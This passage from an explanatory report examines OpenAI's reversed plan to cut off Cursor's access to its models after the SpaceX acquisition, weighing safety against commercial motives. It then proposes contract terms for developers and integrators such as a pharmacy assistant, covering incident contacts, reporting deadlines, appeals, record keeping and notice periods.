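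Truell said he was sorry about the decision, that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", and that the companies were talking. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access past November 12 without setting a new deadline, Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on November 30, and two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool and added the GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections for the use of its models and their outputs. It credited technical progress by both companies but gave no details. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according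 to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

### Safety grounds and commercial grounds

OpenAI didn't mention harm to anyone using Cursor in its post. It mainly complained that Musk's companies had broken contracts. Training a competing model on OpenAI's answers is primarily a commercial harm, but it can also affect safety, since the copy may gain abilities without the original's safeguards. OpenAI's other argument, that more capable AI brought "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, was more directly about safety.

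OpenAI apparently saw no immediate danger in the models Cursor already had, since it left them there for another 76 days. Withholding Astra fits a safety concern better, because it kept a more dangerous model from a company OpenAI didn't trust.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons both to cut off Cursor and to keep supplying it. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the cutoff turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex, which competes with Cursor. Clubic relays, as speculation, two reasons TechCrunch suggested for continuing: OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in Cursor, which it had just bought for $60 billion.

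The public record looks more like a contract dispute between competitors, with a genuine concern about Astra, than an emergency response to harm. The new protections may have resolved that concern, but outsiders can't check while the terms are secret. OpenAI could have made its reasons easier to judge by stating in August what SpaceX would have to change to keep its access.

Although the cutoff never happened, teams that used OpenAI's models through Cursor had to decide over three months whether to test a replacement they might not need. A developer that finds it this hard to drop a large integrator over a contract may also hesitate when the integrator's product is hurting people. Developers therefore have a strong reason to set up the narrower remedies before launch.

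### What to agree before launch

Each company should name a safety contact and a deputy, with a phone number that somebody answers even at weekends. The pharmacy also needs a direct line to the developer, even if it pays only the cloud seller. The companies should test the reporting route by sending a made-up complaint about a wrong dose to the pharmacy's ordinary help desk and timing how long it takes to reach the developer's engineers.

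Deadlines should run from when the first company receives the complaint. If the pharmacy, the cloud seller and the developer each have 24 hours after receiving a report, a warning about a dangerous dose can take three days without anyone being late. The agreement should set separate deadlines for acknowledging a report, stopping the harm and correcting its cause, since stopping the harm is usually much quicker than correcting the cause. Legal reporting deadlines continue to run in the meantime.

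When a complaint arrives, every company involved should keep its records of the request it concerns until the case and any appeal are over. The agreement should specify who may read those records and when to delete them. The complaint form should let people attach their own copy of the conversation, in case no company kept one.

A blocked user should appeal to the integrator, because the developer knows the user only by a code. The integrator needs a way to forward the appeal, and the developer should say roughly what kind of misuse it found. A suspended integrator should get a decision on its appeal from someone who didn't order the suspension, within two working days if its product is important to people's health or work. The block should stay during an appeal if the suspected harm is severe.

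The notice period should depend on the reason for ending access, and the developer should have to state that reason in writing. The periods below are starting points for negotiation.

| Reason | Notice to the integrator | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm that is still happening | None, but an explanation within 24 hours | Stops immediately |
| A breach the integrator can correct | 14 days to correct it | Continues, without the affected feature |
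| Doubts about a new owner | 90 days, with a list of changes that would restore trust | Current models only |
| A commercial decision | 6 months | Continues as before |

With such a table in the contract, a developer would have to describe the harm in writing before it could present a commercial decision as a safety measure to avoid giving six months' notice.

The integrator should tell users what has happened, because it has their contact details and they know its name. Parents who may have been told the wrong dose need a same-day message with the correct dose and advice on when to see a doctor. If the assistant has to close suddenly, users should see a notice explaining this, not just an error message. The pharmacy can write the notice before launch and include the telephone number of a pharmacist who can answer questions.
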